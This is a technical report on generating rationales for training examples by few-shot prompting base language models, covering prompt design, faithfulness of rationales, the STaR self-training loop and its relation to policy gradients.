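# Generating rationales for training examples by few-shot prompting a base language model

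## What a rationale for a training example is

A rationale is text that gives the reasons or steps leading from an input to an answer. Most examples used to train language models have none. They pair a question with an answer, or an email with the label "spam", without explaining the connection. A pretrained language model can write the missing rationales if its prompt begins with a few examples that include them. Developers can then train a model on the completed examples so that it learns to give reasons along with answers.

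### One question in three forms

Take the question "Where do you put your grapes just before checking out?" The options are (a) mouth, (b) grocery cart, (c) supermarket, (d) fruit basket and (e) fruit market, and the right one is (b). It is one of 12,247 questions that Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) collected from paid crowd workers for *CommonsenseQA*, a test of everyday knowledge. The dataset marks the right option and gives no reason for it. A developer could train a model on the question in any of these forms:

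| Form | Text that follows the question |
|---|---|
| Bare answer | Grocery cart. |
| Rationale, then answer | A shopper who is about to pay needs something to hold the groceries. Only a cart does that job in a store. So the answer is grocery cart. |
| Answer, then explanation | Grocery cart. A cart holds goods until the shopper pays. A fruit basket holds fruit at home, and grapes in the mouth are grapes eaten before paying. |

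The version with the rationale first follows an example that Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) wrote by hand for *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. The explanation after the answer is adapted from *TinyThinker* (2024), which gives a separate reason for or against each option.

The order matters because a language model writes from left to right, so only reasoning that comes before the answer can change it. When Wei and colleagues moved the reasoning after the answer in their prompts, two large models of the time did about as well as with no reasoning. Their experiment tested prompting, but training on an explanation can still change a model wherever the explanation appears, because training adjusts the model on every word of the text.

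Terms vary from paper to paper. "Chain of thought" usually means a rationale that comes before the answer, and "explanation" often means one that comes after. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) point out in their review *Teach Me to Explain* that some papers use "rationale" to mean a set of words highlighted in the input. In this report, it always means free text.

### Models, prompts and fine-tuning

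A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to raise the probabilities of the tokens that came next in a large body of text. To generate text, the model draws a token using these probabilities, appends it and repeats. The negative logarithm of a token's probability is its surprisal, and text with low average surprisal tends to resemble the text the model was trained on.

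A base model has been trained only to predict text, so it continues whatever text it is given. After a question it may produce an answer or more questions. GPT-J, the 6-billion-parameter model that Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used in *STaR*, is a base model. An instruction-tuned model has had further training on requests and suitable replies, so it responds to a question by answering it. A reasoning model has had training, usually with rewards for correct final answers, that leads it to write a long rationale (a reasoning trace) before it answers. Older papers are not always clear about which kind they used. Wei and colleagues, for example, say that the "GPT-3" in their experiments was presumably an instruction-tuned version.

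A few-shot prompt gives a model a few worked examples of a task, called exemplars, followed by a new case to continue. The prompt that Wei and colleagues wrote for CommonsenseQA had seven exemplars, including the grapes question, each with a short rationale and an answer. After these, the model is most likely to continue an eighth question with a short rationale and an answer.

Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token training on a smaller, chosen set of inputs and desired outputs. If the outputs contain rationales, the model becomes more likely to give reasons as well as an answer. The model that writes the rationales is the generator, and the model fine-tuned on them is the student. Rationales are self-generated when the generator and the student are the same model, perhaps at different stages of its training.

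### Notation

Let x stand for the input, r for the rationale and y for the answer. Then p(r | x) is the probability that a generator writes r when its prompt contains x. It is a product of next-token probabilities:

p(r | x) = p(r₁ | x) · p(r₂ | x, r₁) · p(r₃ | x, r₁, r₂) · …

Any exemplars are also part of the prompt, though the notation leaves them out. A model that reasons first can arrive at "grocery cart" by many routes, and Zelikman and colleagues write its chance of giving an answer as a sum over all of them:

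p(y | x) = Σᵣ p(r | x) · p(y | x, r)

In answer-hidden generation the generator has only the question and must find the answer itself, so the rationale is a draw from p(r | x). In answer-shown generation the prompt also contains the correct answer, and the rationale is a draw from p(r | x, y). Bayes' rule connects the two:

p(r | x, y) = p(r | x) · p(y | x, r) / p(y | x)

Fixing the answer as "grocery cart" raises the probability of rationales that tend to end in "grocery cart" and removes nearly all the probability of those that tend to end in "fruit basket". A real generator with the answer in its prompt doesn't calculate these ideal probabilities. It writes whatever its training makes likely after such a prompt, which may not match the formula.

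A rationale's position in the training text doesn't depend on whether the generator saw the answer. A developer can show the generator the answer "grocery cart", collect a rationale, and then place that rationale before the answer as though the generator had not seen it.

### Why developers want rationales in training data

Rationales first attracted interest because they improved accuracy on problems that take several steps. In 2022, Wei and colleagues found that exemplars with rationales more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models they tried on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. On single-step problems, the gain was tiny or negative. Models well short of 100 billion parameters wrote fluent but illogical rationales and scored worse than they did without any. Fine-tuning has since eased this limit. *Putting on the Thinking Hats*, a 2025 survey by Chen, Zhou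 and colleagues, describes a large body of work that trains small models on rationales from large ones. Some of the small models match or beat the large models that wrote their rationales.

Before few-shot prompting, training with explanations gave mixed results. In *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) started with a classifier that scored 63.8% on CommonsenseQA. Adding human explanations only during training raised the score to 65.5%. The score reached 72.6% when a second model, fine-tuned on the human explanations, supplied a new explanation for every question at test time as well. Most of the gain therefore came from having explanations available when answering.

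Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, found that explanations did not improve accuracy on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. A network that gave a label and then explained it scored 83.96%, against 84.01% for the same network without explanations. When one network wrote an explanation and another picked the label from that explanation alone, accuracy fell to about 82%. In a hand-checked sample, the better of two such explanation-writing networks produced correct explanations only 64% of the time.

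Rationales also offer some control over what a model learns from an example. Without a rationale, the question about grapes and its answer, "grocery cart", fit many rules. A model could learn what carts are for, or that "grocery" tends to appear near "checking out". Zelikman and colleagues note that random guessing gets about 20% on CommonsenseQA, and simple tricks that involve no reasoning, such as matching similar words, get about 30%.

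Camburu and colleagues measured how often such shortcuts produce correct answers. In their source data, certain words hint at the label. "Sleeping", for instance, appears mostly in hypotheses that contradict the premise. A network trained to predict labels from the hypothesis alone got 66 of the first 100 test cases right, while another that had to write the explanation from the hypothesis alone got about 7 right. A correct explanation is therefore much harder to produce by shortcut than a correct label, which is a good reason to think that training on explanations pushes a model towards the intended rule. This result is weaker evidence that the model then stops using the shortcut when it picks the label.

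A rationale also helps a reader see why a model made a mistake. The answer "fruit basket" alone shows only that the model was wrong. If the model first writes that grapes are fruit and that fruit belongs in a basket, the reader can see that it ignored the words "before checking out". Wei and colleagues read 50 wrong solutions to word problems this way. In 46% of them, the reasoning was nearly right, with an arithmetic slip or one missing step, and the rest had serious errors of understanding or coherence. Such inspection is useful only to the extent that the written reasons reflect what produced the answer.

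### Plausible, valid and faithful

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) make the usual distinction between plausible and faithful rationales. A rationale is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it reflects the process that led the model to its answer. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model was right.

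Describing training data requires a third term, "valid", for a rationale whose steps support the answer. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) warns against confusing validity with faithfulness, since a sound argument for the right answer may be unrelated to how the model reached it.

The grapes question can show how all three differ. Each rationale below ends in "grocery cart". The second column gives an assumed cause of the model's choice, which readers could not tell from the text.

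| Rationale | What determined the answer | Plausible | Valid | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grapes bruise easily, so they need a safe place until the shopper pays. | "Grocery" often occurs near "checking out" | Yes | No | No |
| a: eaten, unpaid. c, e: whole shop. d: home. Hence b. | "Grocery" often occurs near "checking out" | Hardly | Yes | No |
| The last three answers were (b), so this one is (b). | The run of (b)s in the prompt | No | No | Yes |
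| A shopper about to pay needs something to hold the groceries, and a cart does that. | What carts are for | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The sentence about bruising reads well but gives no reason to prefer the cart, since a fruit basket would protect grapes at least as well. A rationale like this, with the right answer but faulty reasoning, is a false positive, and checking only the final answer will not catch it.

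Whether a rationale is faithful depends on the model that produced it. The sentence about the shopper who needs something to hold the groceries would be unfaithful if it came from a model that chose (b) because of word associations. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that, with their own method, a model might pick its answer immediately and then write a justification. Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human judgement as a test of faithfulness because people can only rate how convincing a text is. Tests have to examine how the model behaves. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, so they call for measuring faithfulness by degree.

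In answer-shown generation, the question of faithfulness hardly applies to the generator, because it was given the answer. It does apply to the student, which will write rationales for its own answers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) similarly distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness and adds utility, meaning whether an explanation helps its user reach a goal.

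### From human explanations to generated ones

People wrote the first large sets of rationales. For e-SNLI, 6,325 crowd workers were shown the correct labels for about 570,000 sentence pairs and explained them. In one example, a man is leaning over a pickup truck, and the question is whether he is touching a truck. The explanation is that leaning over the truck implies touching it. Workers had to highlight the important words first, then use at least half of them in the explanation. Software still flagged 11% of the explanations as empty templates, which workers had to redo. A manual check of 1,000 examples found a final error rate of 9.62%.

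Rajani and colleagues did the same for CommonsenseQA a year later, with one worker per question and the answer again in view. Quality was a problem here too. In the newer version of that set, Zelikman and colleagues found the same remark about rivers flowing through valleys repeated word for word more than 400 times, and "This word was most relevant" more than 150 times. When they asked 20 crowd workers to rank rationales, the workers clearly preferred a fine-tuned GPT-J's rationales to the human ones. Zelikman and colleagues took this as a sign that good rationales are hard to get from people, and did not claim that the model wrote at a human level.

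Such sets are also few. Wiegreffe and Marasović counted 65 explanation datasets in 2021, including those with only highlighted words or structured facts. Humans annotated more than 90% of them, and all but one were in English. e-SNLI was among the largest free-text sets for language tasks, while another had only 363 science exam questions and some were even smaller. A developer with a new task will usually find nothing that fits, and commissioning a set is expensive. Talmor and colleagues spent $0.33 per question on CommonsenseQA, roughly $4,000 in all, without collecting explanations. Rationales cost considerably more to write than answers, according to Chen and colleagues.

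Few-shot prompting made it possible to avoid this expense. In 2022 Wei and colleagues showed that a large model could generate rationales for math problems when given just eight handwritten exemplars, and within months Zelikman and colleagues were fine-tuning GPT-J on rationales it had generated. Reasoning models followed from late 2024, beginning with OpenAI's o1. Chen and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, one of these models, as evidence that rewarding only the final answer can work at large scale. Reasoning models generate long reasoning traces without exemplars. A base model has had no such training, and the form of its rationales depends largely on the examples in its prompt.

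## Writing the few-shot prompt for a base model

A base model treats an instruction such as "explain the answer" as text to continue, and the most likely continuation may be another exam instruction. The developer therefore has to write the start of a document in which a rationale is the most likely next passage. The prompt usually imitates a worksheet that stops where the last entry's rationale should begin.

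### A complete prompt

The prompt below is for the question about grapes, slightly reworded. Its two exemplars use CommonsenseQA questions from the prompt that Zelikman and colleagues gave to GPT-J, but the reasons are new and one set of options is in a different order.

```
Everyday knowledge questions, with reasons and answers.

Question: What do people use to absorb extra ink from a fountain pen?
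Options: (a) inkwell (b) shirt pocket (c) blotter (d) desk drawer (e) calligrapher's hand
Reason: Extra ink has to soak into something. An inkwell only holds ink, while a blotter is made of absorbent paper.
Answer: (c) blotter
===
Question: Google Maps and other highway and street GPS services have replaced what?
Options: (a) united states (b) mexico (c) countryside (d) atlas (e) oceans
Reason: GPS services show drivers the way. Drivers used to find their way with a book of road maps, which is an atlas.
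Answer: (d) atlas
===
Question: Just before checking out at a store, where do your grapes go?
Options: (a) mouth (b) grocery cart (c) supermarket (d) fruit basket (e) fruit market
Reason:
```

A good continuation would be two sentences about shoppers and carts, then "Answer: (b) grocery cart", then the line of equals signs.

The opening line makes this kind of document more likely. The prompts in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues, 2021) began with "Let's explain classification decisions."

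The field labels ("Question:", "Reason:" and so on) show where each part starts, and a script can later use them to cut the rationale out of the output. They matter most when an input has several parts. *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts* (Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues, 2021) compared inputs with and without labels on natural language inference. Accuracy was 40.7% when the two sentences ran together and 75.0% when "premise:" and "hypothesis:" stood before them. The model was small and fine-tuned on 48 examples, so the gain may differ in size with prompting, but unlabeled sentences in a prompt also don't show which one is supposed to follow from the other.

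The equals signs are a delimiter between entries. They also serve as the stop sequence, a string that makes the generating software halt when the model produces it. Without a stop sequence, a base model may continue past the first answer, since a worksheet with three entries could easily have a fourth. Any string works if it never occurs inside an entry. Wiegreffe and colleagues used three hash signs.

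The reason comes before the answer because this prompt is for answer-hidden generation. Wiegreffe and colleagues instead put the correct answer first and ended each prompt with "why?", so their model only had to justify that answer.

The exemplars also set the style of the rationales, because the model will tend to copy their length, tone and structure. Both reasons above are two short sentences that name what the question requires and connect it to one option. If the exemplars vary in style, the rationales will too. Zelikman and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning over many rounds and found that keeping the exemplars in the prompt during later rounds greatly reduced drift from the original style.

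The prompt ends right after the colon, with no trailing space. Most language models treat a space as part of the word that follows it, so a space at the end of the prompt makes the model continue from an unusual position.

### How many exemplars, and who writes them

Most experiments have used more than two exemplars. Wiegreffe and colleagues used between 8 and 24. They couldn't fit more because GPT-3 could take only 2,049 tokens at a time, and longer explanations lowered the maximum to 16. Recent base models can handle far more text. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes one that can handle about 32,000 tokens, so the limit now is more often the effort of writing good exemplars.

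The choice and order of exemplars can change results greatly, and Wiegreffe and colleagues did not search for the best combination. They drew a new set for every question from a pool of 115, varying the number of exemplars and shuffling their order. For natural language inference they included equal numbers of each label, and for CommonsenseQA they shuffled the answer options. These steps keep the model from picking up an accidental pattern, such as several (b) answers in a row. Drawing new exemplars each time also prevents one exemplar's wording from affecting the whole dataset.

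In their main experiment, Wiegreffe and colleagues varied who wrote the explanations in the prompt. The original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, a base model, wrote one explanation of the correct answer for each of 250 test questions per task. Three crowd workers then chose between each explanation and the human-written one for the same question in an existing dataset, or called a tie. The researchers ran this comparison twice, first with exemplar explanations from the dataset, then with ones they had carefully written for the same 115 questions.

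| Source of the human explanations | GPT-3 preferred, dataset exemplars | GPT-3 preferred, researchers' exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| CoS-E (Rajani and colleagues' set for CommonsenseQA) | 44.8% | 78.9% |
| ECQA (a later, more careful set for CommonsenseQA) | 34.4% | 45.7% |
| e-SNLI | 24.8% | 40.7% |

With the better exemplars, GPT-3's explanation won or tied more than half the time on all three datasets. When workers compared two GPT-3 explanations, the one generated with the researchers' exemplars won 79.6% to 6.9% for CoS-E and 74.7% to 15.9% for ECQA. The gap was smaller for e-SNLI, at 42.4% to 30.8%. Workers often disagreed, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the direction of the preference, which was the same on all three datasets.

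For a question about what a cat can do, given that it can't talk, the CoS-E explanation for "meow" is that a cat is a small carnivorous mammal. The researchers instead wrote that meowing is a way to vocalize. A model that continues a list of irrelevant remarks will produce another irrelevant remark. When prompted with CoS-E exemplars, GPT-3 even reproduced the dataset's recurring line about rivers and valleys, including its misspelling of "through".

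One or two careful people could write 115 explanations. Zelikman and colleagues took similar care with a much smaller set. They started from the CommonsenseQA exemplars of Wei and colleagues, corrected a wrong answer, and rewrote the rationales to state the relevant knowledge more explicitly.

### Where the explanations fell short

Crowd workers' explanations can be poor, so being preferred to them doesn't show that an explanation is good. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore also had workers rate each explanation on its own. GPT-3's explanations did very well on grammar, factual accuracy and making statements general enough to judge, but badly on adding new information. Their mean score for new information was 0.1 on a scale with a maximum of 1, compared with 0.6 for ECQA's human explanations and 0.2 for e-SNLI's. GPT-3's explanations also often failed to support the label, especially for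 natural language inference.

All three workers accepted GPT-3's explanation for only 46.3% of the CommonsenseQA questions and 31.5% of the inference pairs. Drawing four more explanations for each case raised the share with at least one unanimously accepted explanation to 79.5% and 51.2%. The extra explanations were worse on average, so the gain depends on selecting the good ones. Wiegreffe and colleagues trained a filter to do this.

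The ratings also show a problem with using human preference to judge training data. Workers' ratings of acceptability had almost no correlation with whether an explanation added information (0.05), and a stronger one with its grammar (0.31). Workers may therefore accept a grammatical sentence that repeats the question, but a student learns little from it.

Marasović and colleagues found a similar gap between model and human explanations in the same year. They assembled four tasks with human explanations and allowed 48 training examples for each. They fine-tuned several smaller models on these examples and prompted GPT-3 with as many as would fit in the prompt, between 28 and 45. Their GPT-3 was an early instruction-tuned version, unlike the one in the experiment above. Every output had the form "[answer] because [explanation]".

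Crowd workers rated the plausibility of explanations only where the model had chosen the right answer. GPT-3's explanations averaged 50.6 out of 100, compared with 43.4 for the largest fine-tuned model and 76.3 for the human explanations. But the fine-tuned model, which had 2.8 billion parameters, was more accurate than GPT-3 on three of the four tasks. A model's accuracy on a task is therefore a poor predictor of how well it explains its answers.

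Average scores hid large differences between labels. In the task of judging whether a post is offensive, GPT-3 scored 92.7 on harmless posts and 52.6 on offensive ones. In the training examples, every harmless post had the same explanation, that nothing offensive is implied, and the models learned to repeat it. In natural language inference, GPT-3 scored 66.0 when the premise neither entailed nor contradicted the hypothesis and 27.1 when the premise entailed it. People found entailment harder to explain too, perhaps because there is little to say when one sentence obviously follows from another.

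These scores probably understate what GPT-3 could do. Evaluating a single prompt cost $1,050, so Marasović and colleagues did not try others, and they used the datasets' own explanations in their exemplars. Wiegreffe and colleagues' results suggest that rewriting those explanations would have helped.

### Exemplars from other tasks

Exemplars from the target task show the model exactly what a finished entry looks like, but they also influence features the developer may want to vary, such as length. If every exemplar has a two-sentence reason, the model will tend to write two sentences even for a question that needs six.

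Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, avoided this with a mix-of-task prompt. It contains three exemplars, each from a different task, and then the new input:

(x₁, r₁, y₁) from task A; (x₂, r₂, y₂) from task B; (x₃, r₃, y₃) from task C; x from task D

The prompt uses three tasks drawn at random from a pool that excludes the target task. For the question about grapes, the exemplars might be a math word problem, a product review to classify as positive or negative, and a pair of sentences to judge as same or different in meaning. These exemplars still show that a reason comes before the answer, but they contain no wording about shops or household objects to copy and don't show the typical length of a CommonsenseQA rationale.

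Zhu and colleagues needed this neutrality because they wanted to use the length of a model's rationales to estimate how hard each task was, and exemplars from the same task would have fixed that length in advance. They generated the rationales with the base version of LLaMA-2. Its rationales were longer for tasks where a student model benefited more from training on rationales, though such training hurt the student on many of the 18 tasks. The length of rationales from GPT-3.5, an instruction-tuned model, showed no clear relation to this benefit. Zhu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5's fine-tuning data had included questions like those in the test.

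This is indirect evidence that mixed exemplars give more natural rationales, but not that such rationales make better training data. Zhu and colleagues never trained on them. They trained on rationales from GPT-3.5, which they prompted with instructions and no exemplars. A drawback of mixing tasks is that the prompt no longer shows how the target task's answers should look, so the new input has to make that clear, for example by listing the options.

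### Recognizing common failures

In a runaway continuation, the model finishes the entry and then writes another. After "Answer: (b) grocery cart" it might add a new question about where to store bananas, with its own options, reason and answer. This happens when the stop sequence is missing or when the model writes a slightly different one, such as four equals signs instead of three. Runaway continuations can be detected by a second "Question:" in the output or by many outputs ending exactly at the length limit. A script that reads the last "Answer:" will record the answer about bananas as the answer about grapes. Cutting the text at the first new "Question:" prevents this error.

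Copying from an exemplar can be harder to spot, because each output may look reasonable alone. In Zelikman and colleagues' prompt, one exemplar concerns a wife who feels bitter before a divorce, and its rationale starts by describing the answer as "a feeling which would cause someone" to get divorced. GPT-J used the same phrase for a question about overeating at breakfast, where the answer was "full stomach". After fine-tuning, it also described forgetting, and the rivalry between two teams, as feelings that would cause someone to do something, though the phrase only partly fit. A developer can find such copying by listing the most frequent word sequences in a few hundred outputs and comparing them with the exemplars.

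A rationale may also restate the question instead of giving a reason. When asked for the opposite of remembering, GPT-J wrote that the answer must be the opposite of remembering, and then gave "forgetting". When Wiegreffe and colleagues prompted GPT-3 to explain why a bladder is "empty" just after urination, it wrote that the bladder is empty. Such a rationale contains almost no words beyond those in the question and answer, so a script can flag it by removing those words and counting the rest.

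The prompt may have encouraged GPT-J to do this. The CommonsenseQA exemplars that Zelikman and colleagues printed all start by restating what the answer has to be, then add a fact about the world. An output that copies the restatement but skips the fact looks like a rationale without giving a reason for the answer, so the exemplars in the prompt above start with a fact.

### A base or an instruction-tuned generator

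An instruction-tuned model makes much of this work unnecessary. A developer can ask it for two sentences without a list, followed by the answer on a separate line, and it will usually comply. It also stops when it has finished. But its rationales tend to be written in the style of an assistant. For example, one rationale that Zhu, Xu and colleagues collected from GPT-3.5 uses numbered points to decide whether a one-line software review is positive or negative.

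Further training also makes a model's outputs more alike. In *BARE* (2025), Zhu, Asawa and colleagues gave the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-70B the same three exemplars and had each write hundreds of new items for several tasks. They converted each item to a vector representing its meaning and measured the average similarity between pairs, so lower numbers mean more varied text.

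| Items generated | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Emails | 0.350 | 0.450 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.162 | 0.256 |
| Math word problems | 0.313 | 0.421 |
| Questions about program output | 0.468 | 0.389 |

The base model was more varied on three of the four tasks, even though the instruction-tuned model sampled at a higher temperature, which makes output more random. The base model was not more varied on the fourth task, questions about program output, because it repeated phrases from its exemplars. Instructions to vary the output helped another model, GPT-4o, less than expected. Asking it to write as different personas made its math problems about as varied as the base model's, but mostly by changing incidental details.

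The base model's items were usually of lower quality, and GPT-4o could more easily pick them out as the worst in a group with three real items. Zhu and colleagues therefore had the base model write a first draft and an instruction-tuned model correct it. They then fine-tuned a small model on 1,000 math problems with solutions from each source and tested it on 500 GSM8K questions. The small model scored 21.8% before this training.

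| Source of the training problems | Score |
|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned Llama alone | 17.8% |
| Base Llama alone | 22.4% |
| Instruction-tuned Llama, corrected by the same model | 25.4% |
| Base Llama, corrected by instruction-tuned Llama | 29.8% |
| Base Llama, corrected by GPT-4o | 35.8% |

The correction step accounts for part of the gain, but a base model's draft still gave a better result than an instruction-tuned model's draft. The models in this experiment wrote whole problems, so variety could come from new situations and numbers. In rationale generation, the question and answer are already fixed, so only the reasoning can vary, and the advantage of a base model may be smaller. A correcting model would also add its own style to the rationales, which is a problem if the developer chose a base model to avoid that style.

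### What recent base models can do

The weak rationales of GPT-J and GPT-3 are a poor guide to current base models. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, showed that a base model can reason much better than its ordinary outputs suggest. They sample complete texts in proportion to p⁴, where p is the probability the model assigns to the whole text. This makes likely texts much likelier and unlikely ones rarer.

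This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each next-token choice separately. Suppose one opening word leads to a single line of reasoning with probability 0.4, and another leads to three lines with probability 0.2 each, for a total of 0.6. With a power of 2 instead of 4 for simplicity, lowering the temperature favors the second word, because 0.6² = 0.36 is greater than 0.4² = 0.16. Sampling from p² favors the first word, because 0.4² = 0.16 is greater than 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, and the first word leads to the most likely complete text.

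Nobody can compute these probabilities for every possible text, so Karan and Du approximate them. The model writes a passage, goes back to a random point and rewrites everything after it. One of the two versions is kept, using a rule based on their likelihoods, and the process repeats. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 69.0% at a low temperature and 74.8% with this method. The same model scored 78.5% after reinforcement learning on similar problems. On programming problems, the method scored 57.3%, compared with 53.7% for reinforcement learning. It also kept the variety of the base model's answers, which reinforcement learning reduced.

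The method generates about nine times as many tokens. A developer does this only once, when making the dataset, so it may be acceptable for a small set of hard questions. A later paper, *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026), compares its own variant of the method with three others. Both papers also test Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, which Karan and Du count among their base models although it is instruction-tuned, so only the Qwen results are relevant to base models.

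It has become less clear what counts as a base model, because many developers now add a stage called mid-training between the main training run and any training as an assistant. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a mid-training stage that takes 5–10% of the training computation and uses selected high-quality documents and synthetic math data. The training method stays the same, and developers still release the result as a base model.

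By the end of 2025, mid-training data could include the output of reasoning models. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists reasoning traces from QwQ and Gemini, among others, in its base model's mid-training data. These traces and other synthetic reasoning text make up about 8% of the mix. Synthetic reasoning traces have a larger role in Solar Open, where they are a core component of mid-training.

Such a model still fits the definition of a base model, but some of its training text came from reasoning models, so rationales that look self-generated may partly repeat what it learned from a stronger model. It may also write a long reasoning trace when the exemplar rationales are two sentences long. Developers who want rationales free of this influence need to check how the base model was made, ideally in the published list of its mid-training data. If no list exists, they can give the model a few questions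 without exemplars. Long traces full of self-correction would suggest that it was trained on a reasoning model's output.

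## Generating rationales with the answer hidden

Given a prompt like the one for the grapes question, a base model writes a reason and then an answer. The developer already has the right answer, so a script can compare it with the model's answer and keep only the rationales that end in the right one. Zelikman and colleagues built a training loop around this check and called it STaR, for Self-Taught Reasoner.

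### The loop

1. Put the exemplars in front of each training question and have the model write a rationale and an answer.
2. Keep the rationale if its answer matches the label, and discard it otherwise.
3. Fine-tune the original base model on the questions with their kept rationales and answers.
4. Return to step 1 with the fine-tuned model as the generator, and stop when accuracy levels off.

A rationale that ends in "fruit basket" fails at step 2, but the grapes question stays in the pool. If the model in the next round answers "grocery cart", the question goes into the training set.

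GPT-J generated the rationales and was then trained on them. Zelikman and colleagues report using ten exemplars, though their appendix prints seven for CommonsenseQA. GPT-J's few-shot accuracy was 36.6%, so about 3,600 of the 9,741 training questions would pass the first check. The first round had 40 training steps, and each later round had 20% more than the one before, because starting slowly gave better final results.

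Step 3 goes back to the original model to limit overfitting. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) tested this choice on programming problems with ReST-EM, a later version of the loop. Restarting from the original model worked about as well as continuing from the previous round's model on the kind of problem used in training, and much better on HumanEval, a separate programming test.

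If the model samples a rationale r and then an answer at random, the check in step 2 also gives exact draws from p(r | x, y), which answer-shown generation can only approximate. This is because the chance that the model writes r and then passes the check is p(r | x) · p(y | x, r), which is proportional to p(r | x, y) by Bayes' rule. Each kept rationale takes 1 / p(y | x) attempts on average, so a question that the model gets right one time in fifty takes an average of fifty attempts. STaR doesn't quite have this property, because it takes the most likely token at each step (greedy decoding) instead of sampling at random.

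### Results without hints

The full version of STaR also gives the model the answer to questions it got wrong. These are the results without such hints:

| GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot, answers only | 20.9% | 3.0% |
| Few-shot, with rationales | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuned on answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| *Share of training questions STaR used* | *69.7%* | *25.0%* |

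STaR beat fine-tuning on answers alone on both CommonsenseQA and GSM8K, although it trained on fewer of the questions. On CommonsenseQA, it scored within about four points of a GPT-3 model, thirty times larger, that others had fine-tuned on answers. On GSM8K, its score was nearly double that of fine-tuning on answers alone, but still very low.

The CommonsenseQA result depended heavily on keeping the exemplars in the prompt during fine-tuning as well as generation. When Zelikman and colleagues left them out of fine-tuning, accuracy was 60.9%, hardly better than training on answers alone.

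Twenty crowd workers compared rationales for 50 questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after this training, to test whether the rationales themselves had improved. Each worker saw ten questions and ranked a few-shot rationale, a STaR rationale and a human-written one for each. Workers were 30% more likely to rank the STaR rationale above the few-shot one than the reverse (p = 0.039), which suggests that training improved the reasoning even on questions the model could already answer. They were 74% more likely to rank the STaR rationale above the human-written one, which was often careless, than the reverse (p < 0.001).

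The sample was small, though, and some rationales got worse. For a question about what happens in a museum with narrow halls, the few-shot rationale is that crowding is a common problem in museums. The STaR rationale starts with the premise that the answer should be a cause of sore feet, but still ends with "crowding".

Rationales written without access to a solution can also differ from human solutions. On GSM8K, GPT-J's solutions had the same number of calculation steps as the human ones a little over half the time, and usually fewer when the numbers differed. Sometimes it skipped steps. In one case, it ignored redundant information and solved a seven-step problem in one step.

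### The link to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's parameters to raise its expected reward. Let the reward be 1 when the model's answer ŷ equals the label y and 0 otherwise, and write this indicator as 1[ŷ = y]. For one question, the expected reward is the chance of a correct answer:

J = Σ p(r, ŷ | x) · 1[ŷ = y]

The sum runs over every rationale and answer the model could write. The gradient ∇J is the direction of parameter change that raises J fastest. Only the probabilities depend on the parameters, so:

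∇J = Σ ∇p(r, ŷ | x) · 1[ŷ = y]

Nobody can add up every possible text. But calculus gives ∇log p = ∇p / p, so p · ∇log p can replace ∇p:

∇J = Σ p(r, ŷ | x) · 1[ŷ = y] · ∇log p(r, ŷ | x)

This is an average over the model's own outputs, so a developer can estimate it by sampling. Such an estimate is called a policy gradient. The term ∇log p(r, ŷ | x) is the update that supervised fine-tuning makes on a text. The indicator multiplies it by 1 if the answer is right and by 0 if it is wrong. Fine-tuning only on the samples with right answers therefore follows the policy gradient.

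STaR only approximates the policy gradient objective. It decodes rationales greedily, which gives a steadier gradient estimate than random sampling but never explores less likely rationales. It also takes many training steps on the same batch of rationales, although after the first step they no longer come from the current model.

### Questions the model never solves

If every sample for a question is wrong, its terms in the estimated gradient are all zero. Without hints, STaR left unused about 30% of the training questions in CommonsenseQA and 75% of those in GSM8K.

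Learning to answer easier questions can help a model answer harder ones. When Zelikman and colleagues trained GPT-J to add numbers, it generally did poorly on sums of a given length until it did well on sums one digit shorter. Its few-shot accuracy on two-digit sums was below 1%, but it could solve enough one-digit sums to start learning from them. GPT-2, an older and smaller base model, never started improving, even on addition.

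The loop therefore needs a generator that already does better than chance. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions overstates the generator's ability, because some random picks are correct. Suppose GPT-J answered some CommonsenseQA questions reliably and picked evenly at random among the five options for the rest. An accuracy of 36.6% would then mean that it answered about 21% of the questions reliably and got another 16% right by chance. More than 40% of the rationales kept in the first round would have the right answer only by chance. The problem would be worse with yes-or-no questions, where a random pick is right half the time.

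Reinforcement learning has the same limit. Davis and Recht (2025) point out in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that no refinement of the policy gradient helps if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer. *POPE* (2026) tested this by training the instruction-tuned model Qwen3-4B-Instruct on problems it mostly could not solve. Long training produced some reward on only about 6% of them, and encouraging more varied word choices did not make more of them solvable. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026), however, describes problems that a model fails to solve for many training steps and then abruptly starts solving.

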